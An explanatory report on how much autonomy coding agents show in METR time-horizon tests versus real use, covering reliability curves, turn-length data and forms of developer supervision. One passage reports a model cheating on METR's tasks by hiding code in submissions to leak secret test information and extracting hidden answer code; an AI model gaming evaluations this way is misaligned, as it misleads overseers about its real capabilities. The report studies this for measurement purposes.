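# How much autonomy coding agents have in tests and how closely developers supervise them in practice

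## Coding agents and the ways people supervise them

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits files, runs commands and uses other tools in a loop to complete a software task. In tests, the strongest agents can complete tasks that would take a skilled person many hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at a 50% success rate. In recorded use, an agent typically works for a minute or less between human messages. The median is about 45 seconds in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) and about 20 seconds in the sessions of open-source developers that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected in *SWE-chat*.

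METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as how long a human expert would need for tasks on which an agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate. The 45 seconds measure how long the agent itself works. An agent could finish in ten minutes something that takes a person a day, so part of the gap comes from this difference in measurement. (The 12-hour estimate is also from early 2026. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were also describing capabilities as harder to measure.) The size of the remaining gap depends on which tasks people hand over and how they supervise the work.

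### One session, step by step

In this invented example, a developer called Ines maintains an online shop's code using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The controls she uses are all real. Customers get an error when they enter a discount code in lowercase, so she asks Claude Code to accept codes in any mix of upper and lower case.

The agent searches the project for the word "discount", then opens the file that checks the codes and the file that tests the check. Each of these actions is a tool call. The language model requests a tool, the program around the model carries out the request, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes this cycle as evaluating the prompt, calling tools, receiving the results, and repeating until the task is complete. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a loop started by a user's prompt ends when Claude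 judges the task done or needs more context.

The agent then adds a line that converts whatever the customer typed to capitals before looking it up. Ines has set Claude Code to allow file edits but ask before running most commands, so it makes the edit without asking. Before running the tests, it shows her a permission prompt containing the command and waits for her answer. She allows it. With auto-approve switched on, the agent would have run the tests without asking. Claude Code also has an in-between setting, in which a program called a classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it classes as risky. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists this as the starting mode for terminal sessions in current versions. When Anthropic published its autonomy figures in early 2026, the default was still to ask a person about each action, so older approval figures may not describe the current product.

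One test fails because the agent's edit assumed that all stored codes are in capitals, and the test uses "Welcome10", which the shop has stored with lowercase letters. The agent keeps the assumption and starts to write a script that would convert every code in the shop's database. Ines, who has been half-watching the edits, knows that a partner company's newsletter system compares codes with that database letter by letter, so she presses Esc. Claude Code cancels the running tool call and waits. This is an interruption, in which a person stops the agent in the middle of its work. Ines stopped it before the script could change the database. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it and can restore that copy, but it doesn't save a copy of a database.

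Ines could instead have typed her objection and pressed Enter without stopping the agent. It would have read the message as soon as its current tool calls finished and adjusted before the next step. This is an intervention in the broad sense, since a person changes the agent's course, but a count of stopped runs would not include it.

She now tells the agent to leave the stored codes alone and ignore capitals when comparing. The agent rewrites the comparison, discovers that the shop has both a "SPRING" and a "Spring" code with different discounts, and stops to ask which one should win. When an agent stops on its own to ask something like this, it is called a clarification question. Ines answers, the agent finishes, and the tests pass. She tries the checkout page in her browser and finds that the error message for an expired code now shows the code without its capitals, so she asks the agent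 to show it as the customer typed it. Her message is an example of pushback, which is a message sent after the agent has stopped that corrects or rejects its work or reports that something failed. The agent fixes the error message. Ines reads the diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code, and commits the change, which records it in the project's history. In a team she would probably also open a pull request so that a colleague could review the change before anyone merged it.

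A session is the whole conversation, and a turn is the agent's work from one human message until it stops. If the four turns lasted 70, 40, 90 and 20 seconds, the agent ran for 3 minutes and 40 seconds in total. The session took Ines perhaps twenty minutes, and the task might have taken her an hour by hand. All four turns were short, but only the 70-second one ended in an interruption. One of the others ended in a question, and two ended because the agent had finished.

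In a large set of turns, half are shorter than the median, and only one in a thousand is longer than the 99.9th percentile. The median can therefore be 45 seconds even if a few turns last an hour, and either figure can change without the other changing.

### Where the definitions differ

Studies define a turn differently. Anthropic ends a turn when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Baumann and colleagues count a turn from the user's prompt to the agent's response. They treat a structured question as a tool call that does not by itself end the turn, so Ines's 40-second and 90-second turns could count as a single 130-second turn. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a software vendor, defines a turn as a run of consecutive command-line interactions "bounded by human input". Under that definition, a message typed while the agent is still working would presumably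 end one turn and start another, although Claude Code handles it within the same turn.

Pushback is harder to define. The *SWE-chat* labels divide it into corrections, rejections ("undo that") and failure reports ("it's still crashing"), with interruptions counted separately. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a paper on simulating the users of coding agents, counts interruption as a kind of pushback, along with correcting and redirecting the agent. The two also treat missing information differently. Suppose Ines had let the agent finish its script and only then explained about the partner company. *SWE-chat* counts supplying missing context as a correction, and also changing the requirements midway. The instructions in *SWE-WhatIf* exclude messages that add information the agent could not have had, so her explanation arguably would not count. A high rate of pushback under *SWE-chat*'s wider definition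 therefore does not necessarily mean that the agent made a mistake each time.

### Five ways to supervise

In her twenty minutes, Ines set limits beforehand, approved a single action, watched the agent and interrupted it, corrected it after a turn, and reviewed the finished change. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) objects to treating "human in the loop" as a yes-or-no safeguard because a person who approves a plan, one who monitors a run, and one who inspects the result see different information and spend different amounts of time and attention.

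Setting limits covers everything a person does before the agent changes anything. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), a study based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, distinguishes a priori control from co-planning. A priori control includes choosing how much the agent may do without asking, listing what it must never delete, and keeping a file of standing instructions in the project. In co-planning, the developer and agent draft a plan together, or the developer cuts a task into small pieces. The researchers at first disagreed over whether to merge the two, but decided to separate configuring controls in advance from actively steering the agent. A developer who hands over small pieces will produce short turns without ever stopping the agent, so a log of turn lengths cannot distinguish her from someone who hands over large tasks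 and keeps interrupting them.

Approving single actions is the narrowest form of supervision. The person sees one command and decides whether to allow it before it runs, which suits commands that can't be undone. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* adds that the agent must ask before it acts, since a request made after an irreversible step gives the person no control. The weakness of this approach is that a command shows little of the reasoning behind it. Ines approved the test run without learning that the edit before it was based on a false assumption.

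It is hard to establish whether anyone is watching an agent during a run. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers at work and had them draw diagrams of how they supervise. The developers distinguished monitoring, when they follow the agent's reasoning and edits, from waiting, when they leave it running and plan another task or watch YouTube. Some moved back and forth between the two within one run. An interruption shows that somebody looked at some point, but an hour without one could mean that the developer was watching closely or was away from the desk.

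Corrections after a turn can also go unrecorded. Park and colleagues distinguish Teach, a follow-up prompt that tells the agent what to change, from Manual Fix, where the developer makes the change herself because that is quicker. A manual fix leaves no message to the agent, so if Ines had repaired the error message by hand, she would have been just as dissatisfied with it, but the transcript would contain no complaint.

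The remaining form of supervision is reviewing the finished change by reading the diff, running the tests or trying the feature. Park and colleagues started from Sheridan's framework of human supervisory control, which describes how people direct systems such as aircraft autopilots and industrial robots. The framework treats assessing the result as part of monitoring, but the developers in Park's study saw it as a separate stage. This separation is easier in software than in flying because a code change can wait until someone has read it. Anthropic similarly calls software unusually easy to supervise because people can test, compare and review the output before they release it. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong may commit the change without sending the agent another message, so the transcript can look the same whether the developer reviewed the change carefully or not at all.

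### Independent by one measure, dependent by another

Anthropic uses "autonomy" to mean the degree to which an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. It treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped by the model's behaviour, how the user supervises it and the design of the product. The same model can therefore be more autonomous on one person's computer than on another's. Even on a single computer, it can rate as more or less autonomous depending on the measure used.

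Turn length can be a misleading measure of how closely a user supervises a coding agent. One agent might work for an hour on a detailed plan without a message from its user, who then reads every line before committing. By turn length, this agent is about as independent as agents get in ordinary use, but it has no independence if measured by the share of its work that enters the project unexamined. Another agent might work in thirty-second turns with auto-approve on, for a user who glances at the running program, asks for the next feature and never opens the code. Despite its short turns, this agent alone decides what the code contains.

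*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the first arrangement in general terms, as control that people exercise before and after the agent acts instead of during the action. This seems right for work that stays inside files. It holds less well if the agent can send email or alter a live database while it works, because reading the diff afterwards undoes neither. Control then has to depend mostly on the limits set beforehand.

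Ranking sessions by how much of the code the agent wrote gives yet another order. Baumann and colleagues label a session "vibe coding" when the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code. Ines's session fits that label because she wrote none of the committed code, even though she approved a command, stopped the agent once, answered its question, sent it back to fix a message and read the whole diff.

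## What a time horizon measures, and how it shrinks when more reliability is required

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures time horizons in tests where nobody does any of the things that Ines did. An agent receives written instructions and works alone until it submits an answer or uses up its allowance of time and text. A program then marks the answer as a pass or a fail. METR condenses the results of about a thousand such attempts into one number, the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method in March 2025, and METR has kept its main steps since.

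### From timed people to a curve

The 2025 test had 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, which takes a person about three seconds. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours. The remaining seven were machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, which all counted as eight hours. One 56-minute task asked for a Python script that converts data from one format to another, and the agent had to infer the conversion rules from example files. In an eight-hour task, the agent had to speed up a program for testing stock trades by a factor of 30.

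METR measures a task's length by paying people to do it and timing them. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the task counts as 60 minutes long. It excludes failed attempts, which were common on the longer tasks. Of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded. Where METR has no usable times, it relies on an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of tasks with estimated lengths in the current test at 29%.

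The agent then attempts each task several times from scratch. Kwa and colleagues ran about eight attempts per task, and METR's tracker now describes six. Some scoring programs return a grade instead of a pass or fail, and for these METR uses human performance as the pass mark. To pass a RE-Bench problem, the agent has to match the average score people reached in seven to nine hours.

Suppose an agent passes the 56-minute conversion task in six of eight runs. That gives one point, 75% success at 56 minutes. METR collects such a point for every task, gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, and fits this curve:

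P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and P(t) is the chance that the agent succeeds. When t equals h, P(t) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope b describes how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of failure (failures per success) are (t/h)^b, so if b is 1, a task twice as long has twice the odds of failure. P(t) plotted against the logarithm of t is a falling S-shaped (logistic) curve. The 80% horizon is the task time at which the same curve passes 80%.

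For OpenAI's o3, a leading model in early 2025, the method gave a time horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and they trusted that trend more than the value for any single model. Tasks that take humans the same time vary a lot in how hard they are for AI models, so a test that happens to contain easy ones raises every model's measured horizon.

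### Which tasks make up the 50%

An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds in about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks. According to METR, this falls somewhere between having an even chance on every such task and always passing half of them while always failing the rest. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian checked this across 26 models and 228 tasks and found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs ended in all passes or all failures. The share would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent, with the success rates that the curve gives.

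For a developer delegating work, how an agent's failures are spread across tasks matters about as much as the horizon itself. If the failures are concentrated in particular tasks, a developer who has learnt which ones to keep back can get a success rate well above 50%, but rerunning the agent on a task it has failed will often achieve little. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on every task, a second attempt would help, but experience would not help the developer choose which tasks to delegate.

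### Readings from 2026

Most of the 2026 figures come from Time Horizon 1.1, a version of the test that METR (2026) released in January with more tasks and new software for running the agents. Its estimates for older models mostly fell within their earlier confidence intervals. In March METR corrected a mistake in the curve-fitting, a penalty on steep slopes that had made every curve a little too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the test, so its 50% point lies near the longest tasks, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's note on its modelling assumptions (METR, 2026).

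| Model and treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 h | lower bound only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as failure | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs left out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as success | over 270 h | none given |

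The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which also quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The chart's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview is 3 hours 6 minutes.

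OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has three readings because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR (2026), in its June evaluation of the model, counts as cheating any use of bugs in the test environment, or of strategies that the task forbids, to get a better result. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's usual rule is to mark such runs as failures, which gives 11.3 hours. Leaving them out removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, hence an interval that runs to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. (OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post, though METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

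METR's usual rule seems right for deciding what to delegate, since an exploit is useless to a developer who needs a solution. It may be too strict as a measure of ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. The gap between 11 and 270 hours therefore partly reflects a disagreement about what the horizon should measure, which testing on more tasks would not settle.

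In November METR published a further update, which Kinniment and colleagues present as evidence on the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes added tasks much longer than the earlier ones, and some more open-ended. Models did worse where the work called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Changing the tasks can change the scale, so results from the enlarged test may not match those from Time Horizon 1.1.

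### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually passes and some that it usually fails. Time Horizon 1.1 has about 230 tasks, and none takes a person longer than 30 hours. Once a model passes many of the longest tasks, there are few failures to show where its success rate drops, so the estimate depends increasingly on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

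In its March note, METR changed the results for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the changed results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. This happened because the logistic curve allows for almost no failures on very easy tasks. When a model fails a few of them, the curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, which can add hours to the model's headline figure.

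A few tasks can also greatly change a long time horizon. About 15% of the tasks are public, and excluding them lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from a handful of RE-Bench problems on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings lie within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include some that are actually shorter, so this noise tends to inflate the horizons of the strongest models. One attempt to correct for it lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR can't rule out that the true correction is zero, or as much as 60%.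 Transformer's *Against the METR graph* also argues that the times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. If these people were faster or slower than other professionals by the same factor on every task, all the horizons would be off by that factor, but the growth rate would be unaffected.

Most of METR's reasonable alternative analyses lower the 50% horizon of recent models, and many raise the 80% horizon. The results generally stay within the published intervals. For Opus 4.6, several analyses put the 50% horizon between seven and nine hours, so the familiar figure of 12 hours is on the high side of METR's range. Even when METR capped every task at eight hours, some models still had a 50% horizon above eight hours.

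### What the tests leave out

METR writes its tasks to be self-contained and clearly specified, with success criteria that a program can check. This makes the comparison between people and agents fair, but it leaves out much of what happened in Ines's session. The agent working on her shop couldn't have known about the partner company's newsletter system, and it had to ask her which of two discount codes should take priority. In a METR task, the instructions should already contain whatever the agent needs, and nobody is there to answer questions.

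The people whose completion times set the scale don't know the project either. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer, rather than someone familiar with the code, could finish in two hours. In a small experiment on METR's internal code changes, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and that the agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times. If that ratio held more widely, an experienced maintainer could do a 16-hour task in about one to three hours. A developer who compares an agent's time horizon with her own working day is therefore likely to overrate the agent.

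Mistakes in METR's tests have no consequences outside them. An agent that damages a database only fails that run. Kwa and colleagues list other ways real work differs from the tests. For example, it is rarely scored automatically and often involves other agents, limited resources, changing surroundings and a need for high reliability. They rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors. At a given task length, models did worse on messier tasks, but they improved over time at a similar rate regardless of messiness.

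METR has since found that agents score substantially lower when it judges their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real research work than extrapolations from METR's chart would suggest. He mainly objects to using the chart in forecasts, and METR's figures could be right for its own tasks even if he is correct. But a developer's daily work probably resembles the messy work Naam describes more than it resembles METR's test.

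### From 50% to 99%

Few people would hand over a task and walk away if the agent had an even chance of failing. METR's curve gives the task length for any other success rate, provided that its shape is right. Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of 16 hours, or 960 minutes, and an 80% horizon of 186 minutes. At 80% success there is one failure for every four successes, so

(186/960)^b = 1/4, which gives b = ln 4 / ln(960/186) ≈ 0.84.

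On this curve, a model succeeds half the time on tasks of 960 minutes, or two days' work. A 95% success rate means one failure for every 19 successes, and the corresponding task length is 960 × (1/19)^(1/0.84), or about 29 minutes. At 99%, it is 960 × (1/99)^(1/0.84), or about 4 minutes.

A simpler model gives longer times. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. The success rate then halves with every additional stretch of length h, in the way that a radioactive sample decays:

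P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The reasoning is that a long task consists of many steps, and the agent has to get all of them right. If an agent has a 50% chance of finishing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Under this model, the tasks an agent can complete 99% of the time are only about a seventieth as long as those it can complete 50% of the time. Using the seven-month doubling time of 2025, Ord calculated that agents' 99% horizon would reach a given length about four years after their 50% horizon did. For Mythos Preview, his formula gives horizons of about 71 minutes at 95% reliability and 14 minutes at 99%.

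It doesn't fit the model's published figures very well, however. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a constant failure rate implies an 80% horizon of 5 hours 9 minutes, and METR's figure is 3 hours 6 minutes. Ord himself gave up the constant rate in February 2026. The researcher Gus Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data, which adds one parameter, k, to Ord's formula:

P(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

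If k is 1, this is the same as the constant-rate model. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports that Hamilton found k to be about 0.6 for AI agents and below 1 for every AI model. A curve of this kind through Mythos Preview's two published points has a k of about 0.69. The table compares these three cases.

| Success rate required | METR's logistic curve | Constant failure rate | Weibull curve |
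|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 h | 16 h | 16 h |
| 80% | 3 h 6 min | 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |
| 90% | 71 min | 2 h 26 min | 63 min |
| 95% | 29 min | 71 min | 22 min |
| 99% | 4 min | 14 min | 2 min |

The logistic and Weibull columns are close partly because both curves have to pass through the same two points. The curves can differ far more when fitted to METR's full data. Ord's 99% horizon is 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve than on the logistic one, although both fit the data about equally well. He concludes that the 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

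### How far to trust the short horizons

METR publishes no 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would make the result unreliable. If one task in a hundred is impossible to pass because it is broken, even a perfect agent scores 99%. Kwa and colleagues were unwilling to give a confident estimate even for the 95% horizon.

The calculation is also very sensitive to the slope. METR's March figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, compared with 12 hours at 50%. With those numbers, the same formula gives about 5 minutes at 95% and less than 20 seconds at 99%. Mythos Preview's horizon is about six times as long as Opus 4.6's at 95% (29 minutes against 5), but only a third longer at 50% (16 hours against 12). Some of this difference may be a real gain in reliability. But METR's experiment with the short tasks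 showed that a few odd failures can flatten the slope for Opus 4.6, so the 20-second estimate is doubtful.

A lower bound on the 50% horizon also doesn't give a lower bound on the horizons at higher reliability. Suppose that Mythos Preview's true 50% horizon were 24 hours and its 80% horizon stayed at 3 hours 6 minutes. The curve would be flatter, and the 95% horizon would fall from 29 minutes to about 19. The higher-reliability horizons rise in proportion to the 50% horizon only if the slope stays the same.

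METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI models rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian used a flexible curve instead, which predicted held-out results better. Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are on average hardly more difficult for AI models than those that take two. Both logistic estimates for Mythos Preview, 29 minutes and 4 minutes, fall in this range. Under METR's formula, Mythos Preview's success rate falls from 99.4% on two-minute tasks to 94.8% on 30-minute ones. If these tasks are about equally hard, its success rate would hardly change between them, and a tiny difference in the required rate could move the horizon by a factor of ten. The new curve made the most difference for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so it is uncertain how much of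 this applies to Mythos Preview.

It would help a supervisor to know when during a task an agent is most likely to go wrong, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that Hamilton's result cannot establish this. A k below 1 could mean that the risk per minute falls as the agent gets further into a task, but it can also arise when every task has a constant failure rate and some tasks have higher rates than others. The long tasks that agents still complete are then mostly those with low rates, so the curve for all tasks combined looks as if the risk declines. Ord had already mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

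Zhao addresses the problem by measuring how often two runs of the same task both succeed, which helps to separate differences between tasks from changes in risk during a task. Using this method on METR's data, Zhao finds no clear sign of a falling risk for any model. For the five strongest models in the older Time Horizon 1.0 data, the results suggest that risk rises as a task goes on, as it would if errors compounded. The main analysis of the Time Horizon 1.1 data suggests the same for nine of ten leading models, but for none of them when Zhao uses only the tasks that people were timed on. The method also assumes that a long task is like a short one that continues for longer, which can't be tested with METR's data because each task has only one length. For now, a supervisor cannot use a horizon curve to decide whether to check early or late.

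### Human minutes and agent minutes

All of these horizons are in human task time. In a January post on the limits of the method, METR (2026) first corrects the misreading that they show how long an agent can work alone. On tasks that they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. A 29-minute task might keep an agent busy for only a few minutes. METR does not report exact run times because they depend heavily on the agent's set-up and on the company that runs the model. The 29 minutes is also how long the task would take a person who is new to the code. Somebody who knows the project might need roughly two to six minutes, based on the ratio that Kwa and colleagues found between contractors' and maintainers' times.

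This helps explain why a developer would give small pieces of work to an agent that can sometimes complete two days' worth. If she wants 19 out of 20 pieces done correctly without her help, each piece can be at most about half an hour of a newcomer's work, according to the logistic estimate for Mythos Preview. The estimate doesn't predict the 45-second median turn, because turns also end for other reasons. How much reliability she needs depends on how much trouble a failure would cause her. If she can quickly spot and undo a bad change, she may reasonably give the agent a long task that it has only an even chance of completing.

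## How long agents run between human messages

Most published figures on turn length come from Claude Code logs. Anthropic has reported on all interactive users, Baumann and colleagues on open-source developers, and Jellyfish Research on companies that buy its engineering analytics. OpenAI's published figures for its coding agent, Codex, cover the size of requests and how long the agent runs per day, but not how long it runs between messages.

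### Turn lengths in the logs

In Anthropic's data, the median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the few months before February 2026, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as steady. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January.

Anthropic suggests two reasons for the fall. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have swapped hobby projects for narrower tasks at work. If the second reason is right, some of the earlier rise may have been seasonal too, since the peak came just after the holidays.

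Baumann and colleagues collected the SWE-chat sessions from public code repositories whose developers had installed Entire, a tool that saves a record of each agent session next to the code. Version 2, from September 2026, holds almost 18,000 sessions by 589 users, with more than 229,000 prompts. About 69% of the dataset comes from Claude Code, the only agent for which turn lengths are given. Its median turn lasted about 20 seconds, the 90th percentile was under a minute and a half, and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes over the whole period.

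The people in SWE-chat are early adopters who work in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. Sessions are missing if the developer abandoned the agent's work without committing any of it. The first version, released in April, had less than a third as many sessions and 205 repositories instead of 707, so its figures differ from these. SWE-chat is especially useful because its record runs from January to September 2026, while the other records stop by June. The median changed little in that time, so the models released over the summer don't seem to have lengthened the typical turn.

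Jellyfish Research measured turn lengths using the activity signals that Claude Code sends from its customers' computers, with data up to about late April 2026. It doesn't give the number of companies or turns. The median turn was 1 minute, the 95th percentile 8 minutes, the 99th 27 minutes and the 99.9th 94 minutes. Turn length is calculated in whole minutes by subtracting the start minute from the end minute and adding one, so a turn that starts and ends within the same minute counts as 1 minute. This is the lowest value the method can produce, so the true median could be 20 or 45 seconds.

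Two other sources cover the range between the median and the extremes. Zed, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, publishes weekly turn times for users who agreed to share them. In March 2026, the weekly median for turns with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 47 to 55 seconds, and the 90th percentile was about five to seven minutes. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions from the team's own daily use of Claude Code and Codex, 43 developers in all, between September 2025 and June 2026. Its "requests", which are roughly equivalent to turns, took 4.3 minutes on average, and one in ten took more than 6.4 minutes.

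### Request sizes and daily run time in Codex

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and academics working with it, covers three groups of Codex users: individuals on personal plans, people whose employers pay for Codex, and OpenAI's own staff. Software work is the most common use of Codex, but it also handles documents and data analysis.

The estimates of request size come from a random 0.1% of individual accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data. A small OpenAI model, gpt-5-mini, estimated how many minutes of hands-on work each request would take an experienced person without AI. The share of active users in the sample who made at least one request estimated at an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% by May 2026. For requests of eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

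These figures are shares of users, and one large request in a month is enough for a user to count. People who use Codex more often have more chances to make one, so heavier use could explain part of the rise, though probably not all of it. If all users were alike and requests had stayed the same size, about 2.8 times as many requests per user would account for the rise in the one-hour share. The same increase would have raised the eight-hour share to only about 6%. Users differ a great deal, so this calculation is rough, but it suggests that requests got larger.

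The estimates are also uncertain. Johnston and colleagues tested the estimator on 1,000 puzzles from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and its times had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers. That is decent evidence that it can tell easy tasks from hard ones, but much weaker evidence that it can recognise a day's work in a half-finished project. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the company's summary of the paper, calls the thresholds "directional rather than exact". METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) describes a similar model-based estimator that was checked against 34 human estimates. On average it came within a factor of two to three of them, with occasional larger misses. If an estimate is off by a factor of three, a request rated at eight hours might take a person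 less than three hours, or 24.

Johnston and colleagues also counted how many agents each person ran at once in the week before 11 June 2026, treating agents as simultaneous if their turns in separate threads overlapped by more than 30 seconds. Outside OpenAI, 63.9% of individual users and 67.4% of users in organisations never ran more than one agent at once, and most of the rest never ran more than two. Among OpenAI's staff, only 10.7% kept to one agent at a time, while 28.6% ran five or more at some point.

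Johnston and colleagues added up the time that each person's agents ran in a day. Among OpenAI staff who used Codex on 11 June, the median total was 2.5 hours. The 99th percentile was about 71 hours a day, equivalent to roughly three agents working around the clock or nine working for eight hours, and had grown by nearly 88% since early April. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and know the tools unusually well, and Johnston and colleagues say that the company is not representative of the typical organisation.

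The length of a turn can't be calculated from a daily total, because two and a half hours could be one long run or 200 turns of 45 seconds each.

| Source and users | Period | Quantity | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: interactive Claude Code use | Sept 2025 to Feb 2026 | Turn length | Median about 45 s; 99.9th percentile from under 25 min to over 45 min, then somewhat lower |
| Baumann and colleagues: open-source developers using Claude Code | Jan to Sept 2026 | Turn length | Median about 20 s; 90th percentile under 90 s; 99.9th 55 min |
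| Jellyfish Research: companies using Claude Code | To about late April 2026 | Turn length in whole minutes, including idle time | Median 1 min; 95th percentile 8 min; 99th 27 min; 99.9th 94 min |
| Zed: its own agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March 2026 | Turn length | Median 47 to 55 s; 90th percentile 5 to 7 min |
| Zhu and colleagues: 43 developers using Claude Code and Codex | Sept 2025 to June 2026 | Time per request | Mean 4.3 min; 90th percentile over 6.4 min |
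| Johnston and colleagues: individual Codex users | Dec 2025 and May 2026 | Users with at least one request worth eight human hours or more (model-estimated) | 2.1%, then 25.6% |
| Johnston and colleagues: all three groups | Week before 11 June 2026 | Users who never ran agents in parallel | Individuals 63.9%; organisations 67.4%; OpenAI staff 10.7% |
| Johnston and colleagues: OpenAI staff | June 2026 | Run time per day, all agents added up | Median 2.5 h; 99th percentile about 71 h |

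### Why the turn lengths differ

Rounding may account for the Jellyfish median, but not for the gap between Anthropic's 45 seconds and SWE-chat's 20. A question from the agent ends a turn in Anthropic's count but not in SWE-chat's, which should make the SWE-chat turns longer. Newer and faster models can't explain much of the gap either, because the SWE-chat median was already about as low in early 2026, when the two periods overlap.

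The remaining possible explanation is that the users and their requests differ. In SWE-chat, 18.2% of prompts ask the agent to explain existing code or behaviour, and another 12.6% concern git, the system that records changes to a project. Many of these requests, such as "commit this", take an agent a few seconds. If they make up a smaller share of what Anthropic's much larger user base asks for, Anthropic's median would be higher.

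The 90th percentile in SWE-chat is harder to explain. It is under a minute and a half, while Zed's figure and Zhu and colleagues' figure are both about five minutes or more. In the same paper, Baumann and colleagues report that turns averaged 6.3 minutes when the user wanted code written and 3.5 minutes when the user wanted code explained or tested. If 90% of turns end within 90 seconds, the rest must be very long to produce those averages. The averages may include agents other than Claude Code, or a few extreme turns could have raised them. If one turn in two thousand lasted 100 hours, perhaps because a question went unanswered over a long weekend, it would add three minutes to the mean and barely change the percentiles. The median is therefore a safer measure of the typical turn.

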